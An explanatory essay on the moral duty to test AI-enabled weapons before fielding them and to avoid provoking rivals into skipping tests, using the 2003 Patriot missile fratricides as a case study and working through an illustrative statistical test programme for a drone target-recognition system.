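# Testing AI weapons before use, and not pushing rivals to skip their tests

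## The two duties and the argument for them

Several states are building weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects, identify targets or advise a commander on what to strike. In a 2023 article, *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Mitt Regan of Georgetown Law and Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, look at the years before a war, when such weapons are still in development. Much of the debate concerns wartime questions, such as who decides to fire and who answers for a mistake. Regan and Davidovic argue that a state developing these weapons has two duties. The first is to test each weapon rigorously, and review whether soldiers can use it lawfully, before fielding it (giving it to units for real use). The second is to develop the weapons in ways that do not lead rival states to field theirs without adequate tests.

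The duties can conflict. Testing takes time and money, and a state that waits for results may end up weaker than a rival that does not. A state that hurries, or boasts about its weapons, gives its rival a reason to hurry too. This raises the practical question of whether a state can meet both duties at once, and how much security it would have to give up to do so.

The question is harder to answer for AI weapons than for a rifle or a shell because software determines their behaviour. An image-recognition model may have millions or billions of numerical parameters, learned from examples, that even its makers struggle to interpret. It may work well in one climate and badly in another for reasons nobody foresaw. A foreign observer can learn almost nothing about what the weapon can do by studying its exterior.

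Regan and Davidovic define an AI-enabled weapon as one that uses AI in the targeting process. This includes software that only recommends targets to a human, but excludes a tank that uses AI only to drive itself. They limit the definition to targeting because even a person who makes the final decision to fire relies on an understanding of the situation that the AI helped to form. An autonomous weapon can also select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

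Testing here means the whole process of test, evaluation, verification and validation, which engineers call TEVV. Verification checks whether the weapon meets the specification its future user wrote. Validation checks whether a weapon built to that specification would serve the user's purpose. Suppose an army orders software to find tanks in daylight photographs. If the software finds them as often as the army specified, it passes verification. But if the army expects to fight mostly at night, the software fails validation, and improving its results on daylight photographs would not fix that.

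In the study of international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even though neither may want a war. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, a longer report on the same argument, Davidovic and Regan take the two conditions that matter most from the political scientist Robert Jervis: whether attack looks easier than defence, and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. They think AI worsens both, mainly because so much of it is invisible and fast.

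### Preparing for war as a moral question

Regan and Davidovic place their argument within just war theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a middle path between pacifism and realism that justifies some wars while limiting them. The theory has traditionally had two parts. *Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war, which must have a just cause, such as defence against aggression, and be a last resort. *Jus in bello* governs the fighting, and its central rule forbids attacks on civilians. Neither part has much to do with what a defence ministry buys in peacetime.

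The philosopher Harry van der Linden wanted a separate category for that, *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. It concerns how a state should prepare so that it will begin, fight and end its wars only justly. In *Barack Obama, Resort to Force, and U.S. Military Hegemony* (2009), he argued that a country which lacks "just military preparedness" undermines its own capability to resort justly to force. He proposed five principles of such preparedness and predicted that the new American administration would violate all five, since it meant to keep the country's military dominance. In *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010), he listed six principles and found that the United States satisfied none of them.

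The term was obscure at the time. In *Jus Ante Bellum*, Wertheimer recounts that Steven Haines, a British international lawyer, agreed to speak on the subject at a New York University conference in 2010 before he had ever come across the term. When Haines looked it up, he found one citation, to an anthology containing two of Wertheimer's own essays, and got nothing useful from it.

In his book *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020), Ned Dobos, a philosopher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), asked whether a state should keep armed forces at all, a question that comes before how it should arm. *Is a Military Really Worth Having?* (2021), the introduction to a symposium on the book, distinguishes war making from war building. Dobos accepts that some wars are justified, but argues that people count the money an army costs and overlook five other harms: training that wears down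 a soldier's aversion to killing, the risk of a coup, the risk that an army provokes a foreign attack instead of deterring one, the use of the army in unjust wars, and the spread of military norms into civilian life. He also thinks the alternatives deserve more credit. In UNSW's announcement of the book, *Ethics, Security, and the War Machine* (2020), he pointed to boycotts, strikes and mass non-cooperation, and said the historical record gives no reason to think that violence generally works better.

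Dobos stops short of saying that no state may ever keep an army. Malcolm, who reviewed *Ethics, Security, & the War-Machine* as a full-time member of the military, still thought Dobos had succeeded in making the matter an open question.

The fullest reply came from the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre. *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* (Fabre 2021) argues that war is sometimes a way of fulfilling a duty to protect other people, both fellow citizens and strangers abroad, from violent attacks on their basic rights. Fabre uses an example about swimming to argue for armies. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to rescue a child drowning in a deep pond. But if that person could have foreseen a fair chance of facing such a situation, and could easily have learnt to swim, then they were wrong not to learn. Fabre calls this a prospective duty, meaning that whoever will owe protection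 later must take steps now to be able to give it. A state that can foresee aggression or atrocity must therefore keep an army, provided the burden is not excessive.

Fabre applies that proviso both to burdens that fall on the state itself and to burdens that its preparations impose on third parties. If third parties can't reasonably be expected to bear those burdens, the state has neither a duty nor a permission to prepare in that way. She uses the proviso to answer Dobos case by case. For instance, Dobos worries that armies provoke attack. Fabre replies that everything depends on how likely such an attack is, and she suspects it is fairly unlikely for stable Western democracies and powerful authoritarian states.

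Regan and Davidovic side with Fabre and assume that a state may keep an army and invest in AI-enabled weapons to protect its population. They ask only how it must do so. Readers persuaded by Dobos will find this too quick, and the argument isn't meant to win them over. Regan and Davidovic cite Fabre only for the permission to keep an army, but her condition about third parties already contains something close to their second duty. Civilians who die because a frightened government fielded an untested weapon have been harmed by another state's preparations, at least if those preparations helped cause the haste. The second duty also resembles Dobos's point about provocation, except that the danger is a careless deployment rather than an invasion.

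The field has grown since, but Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, notes that the term still has no firmly established meaning. He wants the term because engineers build legal interpretations and value judgements into software long before any fighting starts, while international law mostly responds after the harm. He argues that looking at preparation lets an investigator trace a machine's conduct back to the people who delegated decisions to it at the design stage.

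Lubin also quotes Wertheimer, who suspected that writers on the subject began with policies they already favoured and then presented them as principles of *jus ante bellum* to borrow the prestige of the older rules. The same criticism could apply to an argument for testing, which many people would favour without that label. The fair response is to set the label aside and see whether the reasoning holds without it.

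### The six premises

Regan and Davidovic do not number their steps. In order, they come to this:

1. Fielding an AI-enabled weapon without adequate testing raises the risk of unjust war and of unjust harm in war.
2. Testing can lower that risk.
3. So just preparation for war requires a state to test such a weapon before fielding it.
4. A rival that feels threatened by a state's AI-enabled weapons may field its own without adequate testing.
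5. A state can lessen that sense of threat at an acceptable cost to its own security.
6. So just preparation for war requires the state to lessen it.

Premise 3 is the first duty and premise 6 is the second. The second duty depends on the earlier premises, because a rival's skipped tests are a moral problem only if untested weapons are dangerous and tests would have made them less so. If premise 1 or premise 2 were false, both duties would fail. The first duty could still hold even if premise 4 and everything after it were false.

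The paper gives three main reasons for premise 1. One is brittleness. A brittle system fails outside the circumstances it was trained for, and the operator may not notice that it has left them. In a fight, the system can then strike the wrong people. In a crisis before any fighting, it can misread a rival's intentions when a human sense of context might have calmed things down. The enemy will also try to cause such failures by feeding the system distorted information.

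Another reason is opacity. The system may be unable to explain its recommendation in terms its operator understands, so the operator must either accept it on faith or ignore it. Opacity also affects the other side, because a government that sees an enemy drone cross a border cannot tell whether a person ordered the flight or a program went wrong, and may feel it has to assume the worst.

The last reason is that automated systems could escalate a conflict too fast for people to intervene. Small mistakes happen in every military operation, and people normally have time to catch them. They might not if automated systems on two sides respond to each other in a cycle of attack and counter-attack. In the longer report, Davidovic and Regan borrow the phrase "flash war" for this, after the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused in financial markets.

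These reasons are not equally well supported. Engineers can observe brittleness and opacity in existing software. The flash war is only an analogy, and its proponents wrote in 2023 that states had little experience with AI-enabled weapons to learn from. The analogy may even understate the danger, since an exchange can halt trading after a crash, but nobody has that power over a war.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, bears on how far premise 1 reaches. It grants that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but denies that this supports any blanket conclusion about them. Regan and Davidovic can accept this, and it makes their premise more precise. A weapon has operating limits, meaning the places, targets and conditions for which tests have shown that it works. A system tested amply over open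 sea may be untested for use in a city. Testing is therefore adequate only for a particular use, and a state can breach the first duty by sending a weapon that passed all its tests to a place those tests didn't cover.

### Trust in a machine

Premise 2 depends on what people can learn from tests. Here the argument relies on *Trust but Verify* (2018), in which the political scientist Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks separate two meanings of trust. One is confidence that something will behave predictably. People can have this confidence in any artefact, as a climber does in a rope. The other is confidence in someone's values. A soldier trusts a comrade to act decently in a situation neither has foreseen because the soldier knows, usually after long acquaintance, what the comrade believes and cares about.

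Roff and Danks see a tension between the second kind of trust and machine learning. As a weapon learns and adapts in the field, its human team can know less about whatever serves it as values, but needs that knowledge more because the weapon's past behaviour becomes a poorer guide. They had advanced weapons in mind. In the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they describe weapons that recognise changes of context and plan beyond an immediate goal, and say these are probably in the near future. A program that labels vehicles in photographs raises the same problem in a much weaker form.

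Regan and Davidovic want testing to produce trust on both grounds, and they want that trust to be calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its performance in that setting warrants and no more. Suppose a recognition system has tested well in desert but nobody has tried it in forest. A commander with calibrated trust would use it in the desert but not in the forest. Too much trust can get the wrong people killed, while too little can leave a sound weapon unused and perhaps a cruder one in its place.

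To test for values, the authors propose building ethical and legal requirements into the tests, so that engineers measure, for example, how well the system tells civilians from fighters, and so that commanders know that lawyers took part. This is sensible, but it looks more like predictability in morally important behaviour than like the trust a soldier feels in a comrade. Perhaps nothing more is available. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, defines trust in a machine without reference to morality or intention on the machine's part. It adds that good performance does not secure trust by itself, and that armies must also change their command structures, culture and leadership. On that view, a state could run an excellent test programme and still field a weapon that its officers misuse.

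Testing also cannot settle everything about performance. Regan and Davidovic concede that the range of situations to test is "immense, if not infinite", and they want testing to continue after fielding, with some failures accepted so long as they are harmless. Tests also address some of the dangers in premise 1 better than others. Engineers can look for brittleness by trying the weapon in snow, in smoke and against decoys, but they cannot try it against the enemy's actual automated defences to see how the two systems would interact. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for escalation between machines, where the stakes may be highest.

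### What would count against the argument

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical claims, and premises 3 and 6 are moral conclusions. Premise 5 is a mixture, because how reassurance affects a rival is an empirical question but what cost is "acceptable" is a moral judgement. The empirical claims alone would not create a duty, so the moral steps also rely on a principle that Regan and Davidovic take from van der Linden, that a state must prepare for war in ways that minimise the risk of unjust resort to force and of unjust conduct in war.

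Premise 1 is hard to check because the answer depends on what the untested weapon is compared with. It is surely riskier than the same weapon after good tests have exposed its faults and engineers have fixed them. But a commander may be choosing between the untested weapon and an old artillery piece, or a tired human with binoculars. Davidovic and Regan grant that AI might reduce civilian casualties, and they want testers to compare each system with the human or simpler device that could do the same job. Cases where a hastily fielded AI weapon harmed fewer civilians than what it replaced would count against premise 1 on this wider comparison. So would a record showing that weapons went wrong about equally often with or without thorough tests.

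Premise 2 claims only that testing lowers the risk, so no single failure can refute it. The premise would be much harder to defend if many weapons passed demanding tests and then failed in battle in ways the tests could not have revealed. Evidence that operators become careless once a weapon has passed its tests would weaken it even more.

Even if both hold, premise 3 does not automatically follow. Many measures lower risk without being obligatory, and waiting also harms people when an enemy is already attacking. Oddly, the argument limits how much a state must sacrifice to reassure its rivals, but not how much it must sacrifice to test. Fabre's proviso could supply that limit, and the duty to test could then be relaxed in an emergency. It is hard to say how far it could be relaxed before it no longer required anything, and governments have an interest in allowing themselves a lot of leeway.

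Premise 4 is too cautious, since almost any rival "may" skip its tests. It becomes interesting only if the chance is substantial and depends on what the other state does. The main counterargument, given in the longer report, is that the risks and unpredictability of AI weapons may lead states to hold back on their own until they have some assurance. Commanders, for example, would not want a weapon that might fire on their own troops. Evidence that alarmed states kept testing as before would count against premise 4. Evidence that states cut their tests for domestic reasons, regardless of what their rivals did, would weaken a different part of the argument, because restraint by rivals would then not affect whether those states test. The best support would be official records in which a government shortened a test programme and gave a rival's progress as the reason.

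On premise 5, the authors suggest restrained language, some openness about test procedures and, in time, agreed limits on use. They acknowledge that a state has to look strong enough to deter attack, and that information that makes a rival's weapons safer may also make them more effective. They write that "there is no formula" for striking the balance. If rivals ignored or exploited attempts at reassurance, that would be evidence against this premise.

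One objection in principle to premise 6 is that if a rival government deploys an untested weapon, the decision and the wrong are its own, so it seems strange to hold a state that tested properly partly responsible. But people do hold one another responsible for predictable effects that depend on someone else's choice. A man who shouts "fire" in a crowded hall, for example, is still blamed for the crush, even though others chose to run. The comparison works for boasts about overwhelming superiority, but less well for a quiet, lawful defence programme that a nervous neighbour misreads.

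Much then depends on how strictly one states the duty, and Regan and Davidovic state it in more than one way. Near the start of the longer report, they say a state must not develop AI weapons in ways that trigger insecurity and lead others to field theirs without proper analysis. In the article, the duty is to minimise the likelihood of a security dilemma. By the end of the longer report, it is to attempt, "in good faith", to balance reassurance against defence. Under the first version, whether a state has done wrong would depend on how its rival reacts. Any government can meet the good-faith version, but the governments it needs to reassure cannot see whether it is acting in good faith.

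## The Patriot missile shootings of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Between the two shootings, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The Army had fielded Patriot in 1984 and tested it many times since.

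Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar and destroys them with its own missiles. Its computer classifies objects using rules written by engineers, not machine learning. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* nevertheless lists the F/A-18 shooting as an AI incident, and it is reasonable to treat the case as a precedent. A computer classified an object, and a small crew had very little time to decide whether to believe the classification. Many AI-enabled weapons would put their operators in the same position. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that military AI will also be software, so the history of older military software bears on its risks.

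The case is also unusually well documented, because a British board of inquiry, a Pentagon advisory task force and an Army psychologist all published findings. In one respect it was easier to diagnose than an AI failure would be, because an engineer could read Patriot's rules and see that one was too broad.

### From radar track to launch

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes how Patriot engages a target. The radar detects an object, and the computer tracks it and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew add information from other sources, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it,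 and the crew have few ways to influence the process before it fires.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army initially told units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step, and the Army came to rely on it.

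The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

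### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board's findings. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

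The board traced the mistake to several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the airmen could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

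The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. This may also be why the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the Pentagon's news report on that investigation, attributes the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder. The board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. But equipment fails in any long air campaign, and this failure was deadly because the criteria were so broad and the crew had little other information.

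### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to the F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Patriots often locked on to friendly aircraft, and pilots had grown wary of them. "We had no idea where the Patriots were," one said afterwards, as quoted by Ding. This time a person made the wrong identification, so the three incidents cannot all be explained as machine mistakes that people would have avoided.

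After the Tornado shooting, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

There was no missile; when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, which crews called "ghost tracks". Crews had seen false targets elsewhere too. In an eyewitness account preserved in the AI Incident Database, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, runs into the command post shouting "Don't shoot!" while operators stare at their screens.

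The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

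An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the engagement, which Hawley thought unfair. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame the crews either. Ricks (2004) reports the father's comments in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* and notes that the findings took more than 20 months to come out.

Commanders had introduced the standby procedure as a safeguard at most ten days earlier, but it gave an order to get ready the effect of an order to fire. Under the first duty, an army that changes how a crew and a computer work together has changed the weapon, so the old test results may no longer apply.

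### How often Patriot was wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot units were deployed. The units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 coalition sorties for each missile engaged.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives three out of 12, or 25%, but he includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at. Two shootings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. This rate is compatible with the much higher share of engagements because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few incoming missiles that even a very rare mistake would account for a good share of the targets a crew engaged. Eleven engagements are too few to make 18% a precise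 rate, but a crew member deciding whether to trust the screen would have wanted to know that it was far from zero.

This supports premise 1, that fielding a weapon without adequate testing raises the risk of unjust harm, so long as "adequate" means adequate for the use in question. The task force found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. Patriot was brittle in Regan and Davidovic's sense, and three people died even though the system had undergone considerable testing.

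### Faults that tests had already found

The Patriot record complicates Premise 2, that testing can lower the risk. The Mode 4 IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had mustered enough support for a lasting fix.

According to Hawley, a series of earlier operational tests, in which military users try a weapon under realistic conditions, had also shown that the automated logic could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' training and procedures never included the warning. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, adds that operational testing had identified the danger of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which was the error that killed the Tornado's crew.

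Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. It uses the waterfall model, in which a contractor fixes the requirements, designs the system, builds it and then tests it. Soldiers comment near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Hawley agrees, and adds that Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on automatic mode, but it had no effect. He recalls that after the shootings, an Army investigator told him the paper had "predicted everything".

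Ding relies heavily on Hawley's writings and on an interview with him, so these are not two independent accounts, but the task force independently confirms that a known IFF fault went unfixed. The waterfall model explains only part of the failure. It may be why nobody redesigned the software, but telling crews that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles would not have required a redesign.

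Ghost tracks are a harder case for premise 2. Ding grants that, on one view of accidents, developers would have had trouble discovering these tracks. A test could have revealed them only if several batteries were close together and following the same aircraft.

An earlier Patriot failure shows how much such conditions matter. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran, so a short test could have missed it. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

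### Testing the crew

The crews' over-reliance on the computer, which psychologists call automation bias, was a separate fault, and the Army had more or less taught it. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also described the Tornado battery's crew as fully trained, whereas an Army board called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Both descriptions can be right, because the crew had completed training that concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

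After the war, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts anyone can do it reliably. People are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and in his view an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If so, the usual reassurance that a human makes the final decision means little until the crew has been tested.

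According to Hawley, Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to which tasks the computer left to the crew, whether people could do them, or how reliable crew and computer were together. Testers could use the standard that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) give in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, that a crew has positive control only if its decisions to shoot or hold fire come from conscious problem solving. A tester could seat ordinary crews at a simulator that sometimes shows a friendly aircraft as a missile, and count how often they fire. The task force wanted crews to train on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and the same scenarios would work as tests if the crews had not practised them.

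By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it had not made the training much longer. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The missiles that Patriot stopped

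The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had "substantial success" in protecting people in Iraq and Kuwait from ballistic missiles. The board's task force counted eight of the nine missiles Patriot engaged as intercepted and the ninth as probably intercepted. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* notes that crews did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land.

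*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Iraq had fired missiles that were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The task force acknowledged that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow but still considered them fairly demanding targets, because they had a short range and crews were trying to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

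Even on Samson's view, an army that kept Patriot at home until every fault was fixed would have left its troops more exposed, and Dhahran had shown that a single missile could kill many people. The nine missiles could easily have killed more people than the three Patriot killed, though nobody can say exactly how many.

The Army had options between fielding Patriot as it was and not fielding it at all. It could have narrowed the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to suit Iraq, made sure that batteries had their Mode 1 codes and warned crews about known errors. The task force also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Narrower criteria might miss a real anti-radiation missile, however, and a crew that waits for a second look may be killed. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. The Army could therefore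 have kept automatic mode for such attacks, within certain operating limits.

Finding those limits during the war also left troops with less protection. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to get permission, so the order in effect put Patriot out of action. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

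## A worked test programme for a target-recognition system

Unlike Patriot, a machine-learning system has no rules that an engineer can read, so its owners learn how it behaves mostly by testing it. They can largely calculate how much those tests allow them to conclude.

In this invented example, an army wants software that watches video from a surveillance drone and draws a box around anything it recognises as a military vehicle. An analyst looks at each box and decides whether to nominate the object as a target to the officers who plan strikes. The software never fires, but it still counts as an AI-enabled weapon. The Pentagon's Maven system does similar work, but the figures for the invented system are illustrative.

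American weapons have traditionally gone through developmental testing, in which engineers check that the weapon meets its contract, and then operational testing. A weapon goes back a stage if it fails and goes to the troops if it passes. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, describes this sequence and concludes that it does not work for AI, because developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change.

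The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, proposed four kinds of test: of the algorithm, of human and machine together, of integration with other systems, and of the whole system in operational use. Its test chief, Jane Pinelis, presented them in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (2021). Each test can be larger or smaller depending on the mission.

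### The algorithm on its own

Engineers first test the software on its own, without a drone or an analyst. They run it on video that was not used in its training and that people have already labelled, then compare the boxes it draws with the labels. Sensitivity is the share of real military vehicles that the software flags. Specificity is the share of other objects that it does not flag. Suppose both are 95%.

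It is tempting to read this as meaning that 95% of the flagged objects are military vehicles. That depends on how many military vehicles there are to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose the drone flies over countryside where 1 object in 100 is a military vehicle and the rest are tractors, buses, sheds and so on. For 10,000 objects, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
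|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged objects, or about 16%, are military vehicles. The software wrongly flags just 5% of the other objects, but they outnumber the military vehicles 99 to 1.

If half the objects in the test video had been military vehicles, 95% of the same software's flags would have been correct, and a supplier could honestly report that figure. Where only 1 object in 1,000 is a military vehicle, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. An army that moves the drone from the front line to a town behind it can therefore make the flags much less trustworthy, even though the software hasn't changed.

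At the original base rate, specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the flags to be right, and to about 99.9% for nine in ten to be right. Engineers can raise specificity by making the software flag only the objects it scores most highly, but it will then miss more real vehicles.

A system may still be useful even if 84% of its flags are wrong, because the analyst has to look at only 590 objects instead of 10,000, and those 590 include 95 of the 100 military vehicles. Its safety depends on what the analyst does next with the flagged objects.

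### The analyst and the software together

For the second kind of test, the army has ordinary analysts review the system's flags and counts the ones they pass on. Suppose they accept 95% of the correct flags and reject 90% of the wrong ones. They then nominate about 90 military vehicles and 50 other objects as targets, so more than a third of the nominations are wrong. If the analysts reject 99% of the wrong flags, the share of wrong nominations falls to about 5%.

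The calculation also assumes that the analysts are as good at rejecting the software's mistakes as at judging other objects, but they may be worse. A farm machine that the software misidentifies as a rocket launcher may look like one to a person too, especially with a box already drawn around it.

Pinelis listed other things to measure, including whether users trust the system too much or too little, have too much or too little work, or use the system for jobs it was not meant to do. Base rates affect several of these. Analysts who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing boxes without looking, while analysts who see almost none may stop checking. Testers should therefore show analysts roughly the mixture they will see in use, although this makes the test long and monotonous.

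This part is easy to neglect. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, held a workshop on operational testing of AI in January 2021. Participants thought the greatest challenge was a lack of consideration for "the human element", according to *Should You Rely on That AI?* (ARLIS, 2024).

### Integration and operational use

The third kind of test connects the software to the systems it will work with. Pinelis's list covers whether the combined system does its job, how long it runs without error, whether it can exchange data with other systems, whether it can share an environment with them, and how well it resists attack. Many faults appear only in these tests. If the video arrives two seconds late and a lorry is moving at 15 metres a second, the software may recognise the lorry correctly but give a position 30 metres behind it. Some of these tests have to run for days to catch faults like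 Patriot's timing error.

Testers also need to know which parts contain AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns of "hidden AI" that users and testers may not know is there, and recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose it. In the example, the camera's maker might have added a neural network that sharpens blurred images. The recognition software would then be working on details that the camera had partly invented.

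Finally, ordinary soldiers use the whole system in realistic conditions. Pinelis favoured small, frequent "tactical" tests that build towards the large formal one, each stressing one aspect of the mission. The invented army might try snow one week and decoys the next, then smoke and a failed radio link together. CNAS adds that technical scores may not correlate with operational success, so developers should keep working with testers and operators to revise what they measure. An army may care less about the share of video frames labelled correctly than about whether strike planners learned of the right vehicle before it drove away.

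Since nobody can test everything, Pinelis also wanted failures to be "graceful". In thick fog, a well-designed system might stop flagging targets and display a warning, while a badly designed one would keep flagging haystacks.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose the army most fears that the software and the analyst will together nominate a civilian vehicle as a target. Each trial is one realistic mission, and *p* is the unknown probability of this failure in a given mission. If missions are independent, the probability that *n* missions all avoid this failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

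Now suppose that all *n* do go well. This doesn't prove that *p* is zero, but it makes large values of *p* hard to believe, because a clean run would then have been a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have produced a clean run no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

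| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 4 years |

Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the army needs 2,995 trials if none fail and about 4,740 if one does. If engineers fix the fault instead of running the extra trials, they have changed the software and should in principle start counting again. There will be some temptation to decide that the failed mission was not a fair test.

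A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the army demands, it still has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 2,995 missions. A strict test will therefore sometimes delay a weapon that deserved to pass, which does real harm if the army needs it.

The army also can't work out from these calculations what failure rate to demand. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000 missions, an army that flies 50 missions a day would nominate a civilian vehicle about every 20 days.

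### Why the sums flatter AI systems

The formula assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. Two minutes of video at 25 frames a second contain 3,000 frames, which would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if they were independent, but they might all show the same tank. Whole missions can have the same problem. Suppose the army flies 3,000 missions in 30 days, and the weather each day entirely decides whether the software works. The army has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between 30 and 3,000, and testers have to estimate it.

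The formula also assumes that test conditions resemble wartime conditions. Suppose a tenth of wartime missions take place in snow, where the system fails one time in five, but the test range never has snow. The overall failure rate in war will be at least 1 in 50, even if the system did not fail in any of the 2,995 test missions, and more trials on the same range would not reveal the problem.

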